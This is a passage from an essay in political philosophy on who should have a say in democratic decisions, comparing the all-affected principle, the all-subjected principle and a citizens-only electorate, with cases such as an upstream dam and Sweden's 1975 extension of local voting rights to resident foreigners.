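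Lagerspetz recounts the bad history of weighted voting. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a person once had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax paid, and each class chose a third of the electors, so the richest 13 to 20 per cent of men could dominate politics. Defenders of these systems argued that the rich had more at stake. Lagerspetz concedes that this argument was at least consistent, and thinks that anyone who bases the right to vote on affected interests will find it hard to say what was wrong with it.

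Angell and Huseby answer that money is a poor measure of a stake. A billionaire may lose a large sum on a factory, but a poor community that would lose a place central to its way of life may well have more at stake in total. They add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. This is a good reply to the Prussians, but it relies on a contestable view of what counts as a stake. Lagerspetz argues more generally that any weighting scheme needs prior agreement on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, how strongly, and what a fair balance would be, which are the things people mostly argue about in politics.

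Two rival schemes try to base the weight of each vote on equality or on justice. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should receive the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Someone who owned property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both, but with fractions of a vote that added up to one. Angell and Huseby object with an example in which Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and so acquire the same interest in Australian border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert's French vote already gives him more power over the world, so his Australian vote would have to weigh less than Brita's. That seems unfair to Albert, whose stake in Australia is as large as hers.

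Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have equal power only when they have equal stakes, and that it is disrespectful to subject people with a lot to lose to the will of people with little to lose. They would measure stakes by a theory of social justice, with extra weight for the worst off. Angell and Huseby accept the argument but not this way of measuring stakes. A poor voter might use his extra weight to elect someone whose policies make him poorer, which would increase his weight in the next election. The scheme also settles what justice requires before anyone has voted, although that is one of the things people most need to decide together.

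Goodin has since moved closer to ordinary elections. In "Proximity Principle, Adieu", his chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, he warns that asking people how much they have at stake would invite them to exaggerate. He prefers to give each person one vote for representatives who deal with so many matters that the stakes roughly even out. He admits that this would not work for a body with a single task, such as a water board. A commission for one river would have the same problem, because the farmers would have more at stake than the people upstream in almost all its decisions.

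### Suitors and job candidates

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection to the principle in 1974. He imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice will affect all four men's lives in important ways, but the five of them obviously should not vote on whom she marries. Weighting the votes by how much each person has at stake would hardly help, since a desperate suitor could claim an enormous stake.

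Arrhenius agrees that the woman should decide whom she marries but denies that this is a counterexample. Having a say need not mean having a vote, and an interest as vital as the choice of a husband can justify a veto. The suitors may still try to win her over with flowers and poems, which she may ignore. Warren similarly replies that democracy rests on the equal worth of people who govern their own lives, which a vote imposing a husband on someone would violate.

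Job candidates are a harder case because there is no intimate choice for a veto to protect. A company that picks one of fifty applicants may affect the other forty-nine far more than it affects anyone on the hiring panel, yet nobody thinks the applicants should vote on the appointment. A better answer is that they can instead claim a fair reading of their applications, and a remedy if the panel rejects them because of their race. As citizens, most of them can also vote on the employment laws that the panel has to follow. Lagerspetz criticizes the principle but accepts a weak form of it that fits this answer well. He thinks that in most settings, someone significantly affected by a decision has at least a provisional right to be heard, which may include a right to be consulted, to appeal or to sue.

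Both answers work, but they make the principle depend mostly on an account of which interests count. If a vital interest can give a woman a veto over her marriage, a nationalist can claim a similar veto for a people over its own affairs. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argues along these lines in the 2024 collection. As Fung and Gray summarise her chapter, self-determination begins with a group that shares values and priorities, and giving influence to outsiders who don't share them can undermine it. Warren answers that the moral units of democracy are individuals, not states, and that a state may not exercise its members' autonomy at the expense of everyone else. Warren seems right about the dam, because the farmers' livelihoods are at stake and the upstream country's decision is not only about itself. Stilz's argument is stronger for matters such as schools or an official language,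 where foreigners may care about the result but seldom depend on it.

### A say without a vote

Arrhenius's reply to Nozick relies on a broad idea of influence. Depending on their stake in the decision, people might have a vote, a veto, a right to make proposals, or only a right to join the discussion. Fung and Gray also count protest, newspaper articles and trade unions as influence, along with a passive kind, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices will affect people.

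The broader idea lets the principle apply to bodies that hold no public elections. Fung argued in 2013 that it should cover government agencies, private companies and civic organisations as well as legislatures. He and Gray open with an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions gain and others suffer worse storms. Nobody has voted on the project, so arguing about who belongs on the electoral roll would not address the problem. Contributors to the collection apply the principle to firms, where it may favour management by workers, to charities that serve people abroad, and to mining companies in places where the government sometimes listens more to the company than to the people living nearby.

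Influence without a vote can be very weak. The Marshall Islanders' petition to the United Nations did not stop the nuclear tests, and the Mytilenian ambassadors in Athens succeeded only because many citizens already wanted to reconsider. Being heard counts as a say only if it can change the outcome, for instance because a court can halt a project until the decision-maker has answered the objections.

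### Can anyone put it into practice?

A different electorate for every decision would be unworkable, as Dahl and Frederick Whelan both pointed out. Whelan added that somebody would first have to decide democratically who was affected, which starts the regress again. Arrhenius replies that the all-affected principle is an ideal, not a method for making decisions. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but they don't calculate well-being before every act, and none of them would put the definition of well-being to a vote. In the same way, we use theory and evidence to find out whom a decision affects, and then use the principle to judge which workable arrangements are better. Some existing practices already follow it, as when parents join the association at their own child's school.

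Lagerspetz finds the comparison with utilitarianism misleading. Utilitarians have a single quantity to maximise, so they can say which of two imperfect options is closer to the ideal. People who think the whole world should ideally decide, but accept that it can't, have no such measure. It doesn't follow that the next-largest group should decide, since whatever makes a world vote impractical or unwise may also count against a national one. Lagerspetz seems to be right about Goodin's version of the principle, which draws no boundaries. He is less clearly right about Arrhenius's, because a scale of stakes does rank some electorates above others. The 5 million voters of the river basin match the stakes in the dam better than the 3 million upstream do, and better than 8 billion people would.

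Goodin also proposed a fallback in 2007. According to a reader's notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021), he suggested that the nearest feasible thing to a world government may be international law that entitles outsiders to compensation when a decision affects their interests. The upstream country could build its dam without giving the farmers a vote, but it would owe them for the water, and the rules for setting the amount would come from globally agreed law rather than the upstream parliament.

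Requiring compensation would help even before any payment, because a government that expects a bill for the damage has a reason to count it. If the dam is worth less than the farms it ruins, a sensible government will not build it. However, compensation protects people's interests better than their autonomy. A farmer who wanted to keep farming receives a cheque but has to live some other way, on terms that other people chose. Compensation also does little for the dead, such as the men of Melos or a Marshallese child who died of fallout-related cancer. And the scheme depends on courts that can make a powerful state pay.

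By 2024 Goodin preferred a more ambitious arrangement, in which everyone affected across borders would have a vote in a higher tier of government with limited powers. Local matters would stay with local voters, and no tier could override basic rights. He thinks territorial electorates once made sense because people interacted mainly with their neighbours, but make less sense now that states and companies routinely affect people far away. Federations already divide up their work in this way. The proposal would still require states to hand over power to the people they now harm without consequence.

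### What the principle is for

Since 2024 the dispute has increasingly been about how large a role the principle should play. Valentini considers it and the all-subjected principle the two leading candidates for solving the boundary problem. As an Italian living in Britain at the time of the Brexit referendum, she was strongly affected by the result but had no vote. She concludes that she was owed a say because she had helped to sustain the country's shared institutions, not simply because leaving the European Union affected her. On this reasoning, many resident foreigners would have a say, but the farmers below the dam would not.

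Zoltan Miklosi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, objects that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy do not explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, starts from political realism, which judges politics by its own standards rather than by standards derived from prior moral principles. He holds that a democracy needs to be legitimate only to its own citizens. Miller finds neither of the two leading principles satisfactory and would rather work with existing states.

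Goodin, Warren and Gray still treat the principle as a foundation for democracy, though Gray thinks it should track power instead of particular decisions. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use, as a tripwire. When a decision gravely affects people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, which may show that the real fault was a violation of rights or a denial of citizenship. Used this way, the principle would have flagged all four harmful decisions in Athens, Washington and Switzerland, if farm animals have interests that count. It would also have flagged the founding of PEPFAR, which greatly benefited millions of foreigners, so the tripwire would have to be limited to harm.

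Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the all-subjected principle, the main competitor to the all-affected principle, faces serious difficulties even in its best form. They argue that the best solution may be to treat it as part of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected by it. Many defenders of the all-subjected principle would resist this because they think a government owes the people it commands something that it does not owe to everyone it affects.

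## The view that everyone subject to a decision should have a say

By 1989 Dahl had dropped his famous 1970 wording and held that the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association", which Miller quotes as an early version of the all-subjected principle. Under this principle, everyone whom a body's decisions bind or coerce should have a say in them. Dahl made exceptions for people only passing through and for those who cannot care for themselves. The new wording rules out his Latin American friend's claim to a vote in American elections, because American law requires nothing of the friend, even though American politics can do great damage to the friend's country.

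### Why being ruled might matter more than being affected

Other people's decisions affect us all the time. Our prospects get worse when a rival shop opens across the street or a foreign government raises a tariff. A law also requires people to obey it, whether or not they agree with it, usually under threat of force.

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy to explain how coercion differs from other effects on people. To run their own life, a person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, which means freedom from subjection to someone else's will through coercion or manipulation. A tariff may remove some options and still leave plenty, but coercion always damages independence, however many options remain. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010),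 Abizadeh gives the example of a servant whose enlightened master offers her plenty of good options. She has no wish to leave his protection, but he would beat her if she tried, so she is still subject to his will even though her life is going well.

Angell and Huseby also appeal to autonomy when they defend the all-affected principle, so the two camps share a value but disagree about what threatens it. Miller thinks that subjection to a government shapes a whole life and carries a risk of domination, and that a vote gives some, but never complete, protection against that risk. Apartheid South Africa is a very clear example, since white voters chose the parliament that made laws that applied only to Black people. The same reasoning has also been used to exclude people. Goodin and Arrhenius, in the collection that Bowman edited, recall that the English radical William Cobbett argued in 1830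 that the insane should have no vote because the law imposes no duties on them.

### Three accounts of being subject

Defenders of the principle have meant at least three things by "subject". A law may bind a person by placing duties on them. A state may coerce a person by using or credibly threatening force. Or a person may live under an authority that claims the right to make rules for them and mostly gets its way, whether or not it deserves to.

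The political scientist Ludvig Beckman defends the authority account in *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2023). He objects that most writers tie subjection to the state, although a scout club or the International Chess Federation can also be democratic or undemocratic. Neither has a police force, so coercion cannot be the general test of subjection. He follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in treating such bodies as systems of rules, including rules about who may change the rules. He takes from Raz the idea that these systems claim legitimate authority over conduct. On his account, the people subject to a system are those whose conduct it claims to regulate, and they should govern it.

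The table applies the three accounts to four kinds of people.

| | Does the law bind them? | Does the state coerce them? | Does it claim authority over them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident foreigner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tourist | Yes, during the visit | Yes, during the visit | Yes, during the visit |
| Citizen living abroad | By a few laws | Mostly only on returning | On a few matters |
| People below the dam | No | No | No |

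On all three accounts, resident foreigners should have a say. A Finn who has lived in Stockholm for ten years pays Swedish taxes and answers to Swedish police and courts, just as her Swedish neighbours do. But almost every state reserves the national vote for its citizens, which is awkward for anyone who likes the principle because it seems to match existing practice.

Tourists must also obey the law, and can go to prison for breaking it, so this view seems to give them a say. Dahl simply excluded them. Miller has argued that visitors consent to the existing laws by coming. Goodin and Arrhenius think that being subject to a government is a matter of degree. Someone who visits relatives in South Africa for a fortnight every few years is barely subject to its laws, but if she spent six months of every year there, it would be hard to deny her a vote. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle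 Extensionally Adequate?*, adds that tourists are a problem for every theory, because an election affects them too. That seems right, and short-term visitors make a poor counterexample, though no existing electoral roll fits someone who divides her time equally between two countries.

Citizens who emigrated long ago have a weaker claim than resident foreigners on all three accounts, though most electoral laws provide the reverse. A Swede who settled in Australia thirty years ago is subject to little Swedish law. An American in Paris is subject to more American law, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but that hardly justifies giving him a vote on American schools. Under the principle, Hungary was also wrong to give votes to ethnic Hungarians in Romania, whom Hungarian law does not bind.

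None of these accounts gives the farmers below the dam a say, even though the dam cuts off their water. The law that authorises the dam places duties on builders and engineers upstream. The upstream state does not send police across the border to make the farmers do anything, and it does not claim to govern them.

### What happened when Sweden let foreigners vote

Sweden tested the clearest of these cases in 1975, when it gave foreigners who had lived there for three years the vote in local and regional elections. They first voted in 1976. Ericsson (2020) concludes in *Enfranchisement as a Tool for Integration* that the reformers mainly wanted to speed up immigrants' integration. They weren't trying to apply a theory of democracy. At least 45 democracies have since given resident foreigners some kind of vote, but only a handful, including New Zealand and Uruguay, let them vote in national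 elections.

The effects of giving foreign residents the vote are hard to measure because governments do not extend the vote at random. If towns could choose, those that included foreign residents might already have been planning to spend more on them. Vernby (2013), in *Inclusion and Public Policy*, avoided this problem because the Swedish reform was national. It changed every municipality's electorate at once, by an amount that depended on how many foreigners already lived there, not on what the local council wanted. Newly eligible voters made up between 0.2 and 14.7 per cent of the electorate, depending on the municipality. Vernby could then test whether policy changed more where the electorate had changed more.

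Spending on education and on social and family services rose substantially in municipalities where non-citizens were a non-negligible share of voters, and Vernby calls the effect large. Advocates of non-citizen voting who cite his work put the increase at up to 6 per cent. The average local income tax rate also rose, from 14.6 to 15.7 per cent after the 1976 election, a jump that later elections did not repeat. It rose more where there were more non-citizens, and the extra tax was concentrated in places where the previous election had been so close that non-citizens' votes could have reversed the result.

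This bears on Miller's worry that adding people to an electorate may change nothing, or may even backfire if the existing majority hardens its position. In Sweden it did change something, mostly where there were enough new voters to threaten the majority. A small group of newcomers in a town with a safe majority got much less, as Miller's argument would predict. The results are also evidence against a backlash strong enough to cut the services that immigrants used, although spending figures would not show resentment that left the budget unchanged. Sweden in 1976 was an easy place to extend the vote to foreign residents, because their incomes and jobs were much like those of citizens. I would not expect a divided city with a poorer immigrant population to respond the same way.

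Immigrants' turnout has been disappointing. *Voting and social inclusion in Sweden* (2011) reports that, three decades after the reform, people saw it as substantially lower than that of native-born citizens. This may be partly because the reform left out the elections people care about most. PoliSciData, which summarises political science research, describes a comparison of otherwise similar Swedish residents who could and could not vote nationally. The comparison implies that the right to vote nationally would raise non-citizens' turnout by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Low turnout affects more than election results. In *The case for residence based voting*, James (2025) argues for giving all adult residents of the United Kingdom the vote because parties attend to people who have a vote and are likely to use it, and journalists follow the parties. A group that seldom votes gets less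 of that attention.

### Whether a border rules the people it keeps out

Abizadeh extends the principle beyond resident foreigners to foreigners outside the state. He argues that a democracy must justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power. He also argues that border control is coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens, citing police dogs, electric wires, detention and deportation. A democracy must therefore justify its border policy to foreigners too.

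Abizadeh takes justification to require more than good reasons. On the liberal view, as he presents it, a government needs reasons that every free and equal person could accept. He argues that democracy also requires giving people the opportunity to take part in making the rules. He concludes that a state has a right to settle its border policy alone only if a body in which foreigners also take part has given it that right. This doesn't mean borders must be open, since citizens and foreigners might together choose to keep them closed. He points out that Ontario and Manitoba jointly control movement across their border through federal institutions.

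The usual reply is that a people cannot govern itself unless it chooses its own members. Abizadeh answers that this assumes we already know who the people is. He imagines a world with two states and five groups of equal size. A and B want to live only with each other, and so do D and E. C wants to join D and E, and A and B would also prefer C to go there. If D and E can shut C out, C has to live with A and B, and three of the five groups are unhappy. If C gets in, only two are. So even if all that matters is whom people want to live with, the preferences of people outside a border count too.

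Miller answered him in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), which distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something. As Mendoza (2020) restates the point in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, a border guard stops a migrant from entering one particular country without making her do anything, and leaves her other options open. Miller gives the example of Jane, who tells Peter that she won't come with him if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. Jane has ruled out one way for Peter to spend an evening with her, but nobody would say that she has invaded his autonomy.

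Abizadeh replies with a different Jane, who will kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still go to every other restaurant in town, but this is plainly coercion. The threat of force makes it coercive, and border control also involves force. He adds that Miller's distinction would exempt far too much. The law against murder also prevents people from doing only one specific thing, and nobody thinks a government may adopt its criminal law without answering to the people who have to obey it. Miller himself made a similar objection to the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1989, writing that a threat coerces people if it changes what they do, even if they never suffer the penalty.

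Abizadeh makes the stronger case in the exchange over the word "coercion", but it is less clear that he has shown that foreigners should have a vote. Most of the world's 8 billion people will never try to enter Sweden, and its border guards make no difference to how they live. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a later critique, holds that coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. This condition would cover a resident, but probably not someone whom an airline turns away at check-in.

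Miller's position also leaves more room for outsiders than it may seem to. He accepts that preventing people from doing something invades their autonomy, and requires democratic justification, if it leaves them without an adequate range of worthwhile options. A refugee whom every safe country refuses is in that position, as is someone whom border guards detain rather than merely turn back. *Dangerous daydreams* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, accuses defenders of restrictive controls of imagining borders that no state has ever enforced, and cites the 2018 American policy of taking migrant children from their parents. People at the border or in detention seem to have a strong claim to a say, while the claim of those who have never thought of coming seems weak.

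### Laws that apply everywhere

States also make laws for people who never enter their territory. Goodin argued in 2016 that such laws make the all-subjected principle nearly global, and that anyone who hopes to use it to keep the electorate small "will be sorely disappointed". Every state may try pirates, whatever their nationality. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. Some laws against war crimes, the bribery of officials and the sexual abuse of children apply just as widely. If these American laws bind everyone in the world, and everyone bound by a law should have a say in it, then everyone in the world should have a say in them.

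Miller answers first that this subjection exists only on paper. He remarks that few non-Americans knew they could face American charges for such offences until they read Goodin, so the laws can hardly have been shaping their lives. He also argues that a state that makes law for the whole world has extended its domain too far, and should withdraw the law rather than enlarge the electorate. States could deal with cross-border crime through agreements with one another.

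Andrić uses this second answer as a reason for preferring the all-subjected principle. Under that principle, a state can always avoid the duty to include the whole world by not making laws for the whole world. It cannot do so under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, because even the laws a state never makes count. But withdrawing worldwide laws could leave some torturers and war criminals unprosecuted. States began to claim jurisdiction over them partly because their own governments would not prosecute them, and a reciprocal agreement with such a government is worth little. Andrić accepts that a worldwide law without a worldwide vote may be right on balance, although it involves some loss of democracy.

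### Does the principle pick out the right people?

Andrić defends the principle against Goodin but then rejects it with an example of his own. Lazyland admires the traffic laws of its neighbour Bureaucracia. To avoid writing its own, it passes a single law making whatever traffic law Bureaucracia has valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then votes on a speed limit, which would also bind the Lazylanders, who strongly oppose it. If everyone bound by a decision should have a say in it, the Lazylanders should have a vote in Bureaucracia.

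Andrić thinks the Lazylanders obviously should not get a vote on Bureaucracia's law just because their own law copies it, and most people will agree. A man who decides to copy every hat another man buys does not gain a right to help choose the hats. The view cannot avoid the problem by excluding laws that bind people only indirectly, because a judge's sentence also binds people only through some other law, and democracies still insist that its authority come from the people. To make the example count against the coercion account as well, Andrić supposes that Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's roads by agreement and fine its drivers. Bureaucracia then both makes the law and enforces it on the Lazylanders, but they still should not get a vote on its speed limit. If they dislike the arrangement, they can repeal their own law and end the patrols.

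The example does the most damage to the two accounts Andrić aimed it at. Beckman's account seems to handle it better, because it depends on whose conduct a body claims to regulate, and the Bureaucracians, as Andrić says, claim to govern only themselves. A defender could also add an exception for people who have freely put themselves under a foreign law and can freely leave it, much as Miller treats tourists. Neither repair seems far-fetched, but they show that binding and coercing are not quite what matters, and that the principle needs some idea of one group imposing its rule on another.

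Goodin and Arrhenius criticize the view from the opposite direction, by asking what a law binds a person to do. The American conscription law of 1917 required men aged 21 to 30 to register. On a narrow reading, only men of that age living in the United States were subject to the law, so only they should have had a vote on it. On a wide reading, everyone had a conditional duty to register if they were a man of that age living in the United States. The law then bound even a grandmother in Peru, who complied without doing anything, so she should have had a vote too.

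Mixing the readings gives the result most people want: the law binds only people in the country, but it binds all of them conditionally. Goodin and Arrhenius object that the idea of subjection gives no reason to prefer this mixture, and that it is attractive because it reproduces the electorates we already have. The narrow reading has worse results in other cases. For example, only the people who run the factories would vote on a law against polluting a river, while the people who drink from it would have no vote.

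To get around this, Miller suggested in 2009 that people have a claim if a significant proportion of a state's laws apply to them, which would include residents and leave out both the grandmother and the tourist. But there is no fixed way to count laws, since a parliament can put the same duties into one statute or twenty. A count would also be the wrong measure, because a person to whom only five of a country's laws apply might still go to prison under any of them. Goodin and Arrhenius see no way to decide which laws matter enough except by how much they affect the person's life, which brings back the all-affected principle.

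Many state decisions are not laws. A government may go to war, leave a treaty or declare an emergency without telling any citizen to do anything, and citizens surely have as good a claim to a say in the war as in traffic laws. Such cases are part of why Goodin and Arrhenius would merge the all-subjected principle into the all-affected one.

The argument about thresholds shows that we need to know how much a government's rule matters to a person before we can tell whether they have a claim to a say. It does not show that someone equally affected but not ruled has an equal claim, which is what the two camps disagree about. A defender of the all-subjected principle can accept that being ruled comes in degrees, measure those degrees by their effects on people's lives, and still hold that people who are not ruled at all have no claim.

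### People who are harmed but not ruled

On this view, people whom a decision harms without placing them under a duty have no claim to a say in it. This excludes the farmers below the dam, the people of Melos until the Athenian fleet arrived, and the patients abroad whose clinics closed when American aid stopped. Pollution, trade policy and supplying arms for other people's wars can also do grave harm across a border without placing anyone there under a duty.

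By contrast, all three accounts would have given the people of Bikini a say, because the United States ruled them when it carried out most of its tests. If it had governed only an empty atoll nearby and the wind had carried the same fallout to their homes, the cancers would have been the same, but none of the three accounts would have given them a say. If a government owes a say to the people it rules but not to others it harms, it can avoid owing people a say by not ruling them.

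In 2008 Abizadeh defined a coercive act as one that directly deprives a person of options that she would otherwise have had. By this definition, the dam might seem to coerce the farmers, because it deprives them of the option of growing crops. But the rival shop across the street takes away options too. If every loss of options counted as coercion, almost everyone whom a decision affects would also be subject to it, and the principle would lose the feature that made it attractive. The 2010 argument focuses on physical force, which the upstream government never has to use against the farmers.

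Miller thinks such people still have some claims. Anyone whose interests a decision seriously affects can demand that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration, and can sometimes demand to be consulted. In his view these are claims to just treatment, and they seldom amount to a right to join in the decision. The farmers therefore depend on how seriously the upstream voters take a duty of justice towards people who have no vote in the decision.

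## The view that citizens alone should vote

A bounded demos is an electorate limited to the members of one state or people. Its defenders would say that the dam referendum had the right voters, and that the 3 million people upstream may owe the farmers a great deal, but not a vote. Many people believe this simply because elections already work that way, but Song has a better reason. She thinks democracy needs a limited group of people who keep making decisions together, and that giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would damage what makes a vote worth having.

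Song starts from political equality, which she treats as part of what democracy is. Members need equal voting rights, freedom of speech and religion, and a real chance to influence decisions, which poverty or lack of free time can take away. Securing these conditions requires a common authority to make laws, settle disputes and enforce the results, because people disagree about their rights and sometimes ignore the ones they agree on. Song accepts that modern states took on this role through an accident of history, but she thinks it matters morally that they fill it.

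Equality in turn depends on solidarity, by which she means that members give some weight to one another's interests for their own sake. Self-interest is enough for people to support unemployment insurance, since almost anyone might lose a job, but food aid for the poor depends on better-off voters caring about people whose help they will probably never need. Large gaps in wealth also become gaps in political influence, so a democracy without solidarity would tend to lose its equality.

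### Why losers accept losing

In any single vote the majority gets its way and the minority usually gets nothing, so Miller thinks equal influence is possible only over a series of votes. Suppose a town votes on ten issues, the result is always 60 to 40 per cent, and the majority is a new random mix of people each time. The average person wins six votes out of ten, and any particular person has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten. If the same 60 per cent win every time, the other 40 per cent lose all ten, although they have the same voting rights as the majority.

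People have a reason to accept losing a vote if they expect to win some later ones. Song says that someone who gives up a strongly held position for the sake of agreement expects others to do the same in future. Miller adds that solidarity leads people to obey laws they voted against, which matters because no democracy can rely mainly on force. Solidarity also makes majorities reluctant to impose policies that would divide the community.

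Miller concludes that a border should enclose people whose interests, including cultural ones, overlap on many matters, so that no permanent majority forms. If a majority settles every question of language and schooling in its own favour, the minority lacks equality even though it can vote. In such a case Miller would consider letting a region secede, giving it more powers within a federation, or moving the disputed subjects to another level of government. He expects his test to favour existing borders often, but he does not defend borders merely because they exist.

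### An electorate that changes with every issue

Song argues that the all-affected and all-subjected principles both call for "different demoi for different decisions". Suppose the 5 million people of the river basin vote down the dam and never vote together again. The farmers will have no later vote in which to support an upstream project in return, and the 1.8 million upstream supporters of the dam will have little reason to trust them or accept the result.

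Every decision would also begin with a dispute about who it affects, and Song expects such disputes to take up most of politics. The political scientist Ian Shapiro has pointed out that courts already separate strong from weak claims of injury when people sue for damages. Song replies that tracing a policy's effects across borders is much harder, especially if the electorate keeps changing.

Representatives would also be less accountable. A member of parliament must face the same voters again in four years, whereas a representative elected by the people affected by one dam would have no voters to face once the dam was finished.

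A permanent world electorate would avoid the instability, but Song rejects that too. She repeats Kant's warning that a world government would become despotic, and adds that people have little reason to take part when theirs is one vote among billions. Her evidence that larger electorates work worse is thin. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta but differs little among the rest, so it gives no reason to expect an electorate of 5 million to work worse than one of 3 million. The economist Andrew Rose found in 2006 that larger countries scored better on two standard measures of democracy. Song fairly objects that Switzerland counts as fully democratic from the 1840s on one of those measures, long before Swiss women could vote.

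Her argument works well against a new electorate for every issue, but less well against a standing parliament for a river basin or the higher tier of government that Goodin proposes, where the same people would meet repeatedly over many matters. It is an open question whether people in two countries would come to trust one another, but the citizens of most large states were once strangers too.

The argument also doesn't quite support limiting the vote to citizens. The long-settled Finn in Stockholm depends on the same institutions as her neighbours and will still live there at the next election. Song would let long-term residents vote if doing so is compatible with political equality for existing citizens. The Swedish reform of 1975 suggests that it can be, at least in local elections.

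### Borders that came from conquest and accident

Many of the world's borders come from wars, royal marriages and colonial treaties, which seems an odd way to choose a group of political equals. Song and Miller accept this history but think the question is whether the people now inside a border can live together as equals, regardless of how the border was drawn.

This is a reasonable answer, but it seems to allow a conquest to become legitimate once the conquerors have settled. Within a few generations, the descendants of the Athenian colonists on Melos might have formed as equal and close a community as any in Greece. Song allows that a historical injustice can be a good reason to redraw a border, but that reason can't come from her argument about equality and solidarity, which would favour the colonists.

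Someone must also apply Miller's test. A region that wants to secede will call itself a permanent minority, while the rest of the country will point to the votes the region has won. If they hold a referendum, they must first decide whether the whole country takes part or only the region.

Miller has defended national identity as a source of solidarity, and Song thinks a shared political culture may be enough. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), Abizadeh observes that cultural nationalists and democratic theorists both try to justify political power through collective self-rule, so both must say who the collective is. A shared culture often cannot settle this, because cultures seldom have sharp edges. Even in Schleswig, officials needed a vote to find the line between Danes and Germans.

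### Nearness as a stand-in

The legal philosopher Waldron (2011) defends the territorial state in *The Principle of Proximity*. Following Kant, he holds that a political community should unite people who are "unavoidably side by side", because neighbours have the most frequent and varied conflicts. Managing those conflicts, he argues, takes a dense and complex body of law, which needs a state. He defends this view against critics who think it neglects the trust that people must have before they can form a political community.

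Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, calls the appeal to proximity the best principled defence of existing electorates, but argues that it is out of date. Neighbours usually interact more often and more predictably than strangers do, on more subjects and with deeper effects. People whose actions affect each other all gain by deciding some things together, and when the same disputes keep coming up, standing rules take less effort than bargaining afresh each time. These reasons depend on how much people interact, and nearness has only ever been a rough sign of that.

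Citizenship was once a good sign of who would be affected by a decision. Goodin cites a description of an eleventh-century parish near Paris where about 80 people produced virtually everything they consumed. Now a government can ruin farmers on another continent by dumping its surplus crops on their market. Goodin concludes that people who interact closely enough should vote together wherever they live.

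Another problem with nearness is that it comes in degrees. *Putting proximity in its place* (2020), an article on Kant's political thought, argues that nearness therefore cannot divide the world into peoples or territories, though it can serve as a guiding ideal. Copenhagen is far closer to the Barsebäck power station than Stockholm is, so a rule based on distance alone would have given the Danes more say than most Swedes.

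These criticisms weaken Waldron's argument more than Song's. Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, is more than 1,300 km from Malmö, and most people in the two cities never deal with one another directly. But they pay taxes to the same treasury and elect the same parliament, which is what matters to Song. Goodin can answer that people could build shared institutions on a larger scale, as Europeans have begun to do. He and Song would then disagree about how much trust has to exist before such institutions can work, and neither has much evidence on that.

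### How a closed electorate passes on its costs

Goodin also suspects that many people defend a closed electorate to protect their privileges. In nineteenth-century Britain, middle-class men won the vote in 1832 and were then slow to share it with workers. But outsiders can suffer even if no voter is selfish, because politicians lose no votes when outsiders are harmed.

Dams provide some of the best evidence on whether governments care less about damage abroad. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, modelled the locations of major dams worldwide and found that dams were more common in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country, as one would expect if governments did care less. They also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce the effect.

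Fan (2025), in *Dam Thy Neighbor*, measured the economic damage that hydroelectric dams do downstream. She compared places close to each other on the same river systems that drew different shares of their water from a dammed stretch, and used the growth of night-time lights as a sign of economic activity. Dams slowed that growth downstream by about 2 per cent of its average rate between 2001 and 2013, mostly on irrigated cropland. The losses abroad were at least as large as those in the country that built the dam.

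The domestic losses matter to this argument because people downstream in the same country were harmed even though they belonged to the state that built the dam. Compensation or cheap electricity may have made up for the damage. Both studies also include dams built by unelected governments, so they show that states harm foreigners, which is a little different from showing that closed electorates do. An upstream dictator might be worse for foreigners than a closed electorate.

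### What outsiders can claim instead of a vote

Miller would give the farmers due consideration instead of a vote, and international law has moved the same way. In *Rivers* (2026), Criddle and Fox-Decent describe how it came to require upstream and downstream states to consult and negotiate in good faith over shared rivers. But a government can consult its neighbours and then do what it had planned. Ethiopia finished the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD) on the Nile after years of talks with Egypt and Sudan. In November 2026, more than a year after its inauguration, both countries were still demanding a binding agreement, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026).

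Defenders of letting only citizens vote can add that most outsiders have states of their own, which can look after them and make treaties. This often works. Kyrgyzstan gets 40 per cent of its electricity from a dam on the Naryn river, and in a drought it wants to hold back water that farmers in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan need. Fan recounts that during one recent drought those two countries sold Kyrgyzstan cheap electricity and it let the river flow, so the farmers got their water without a vote in Kyrgyz elections. When American aid stopped in 2025, many people stayed on HIV treatment partly because their own governments paid for more of it.

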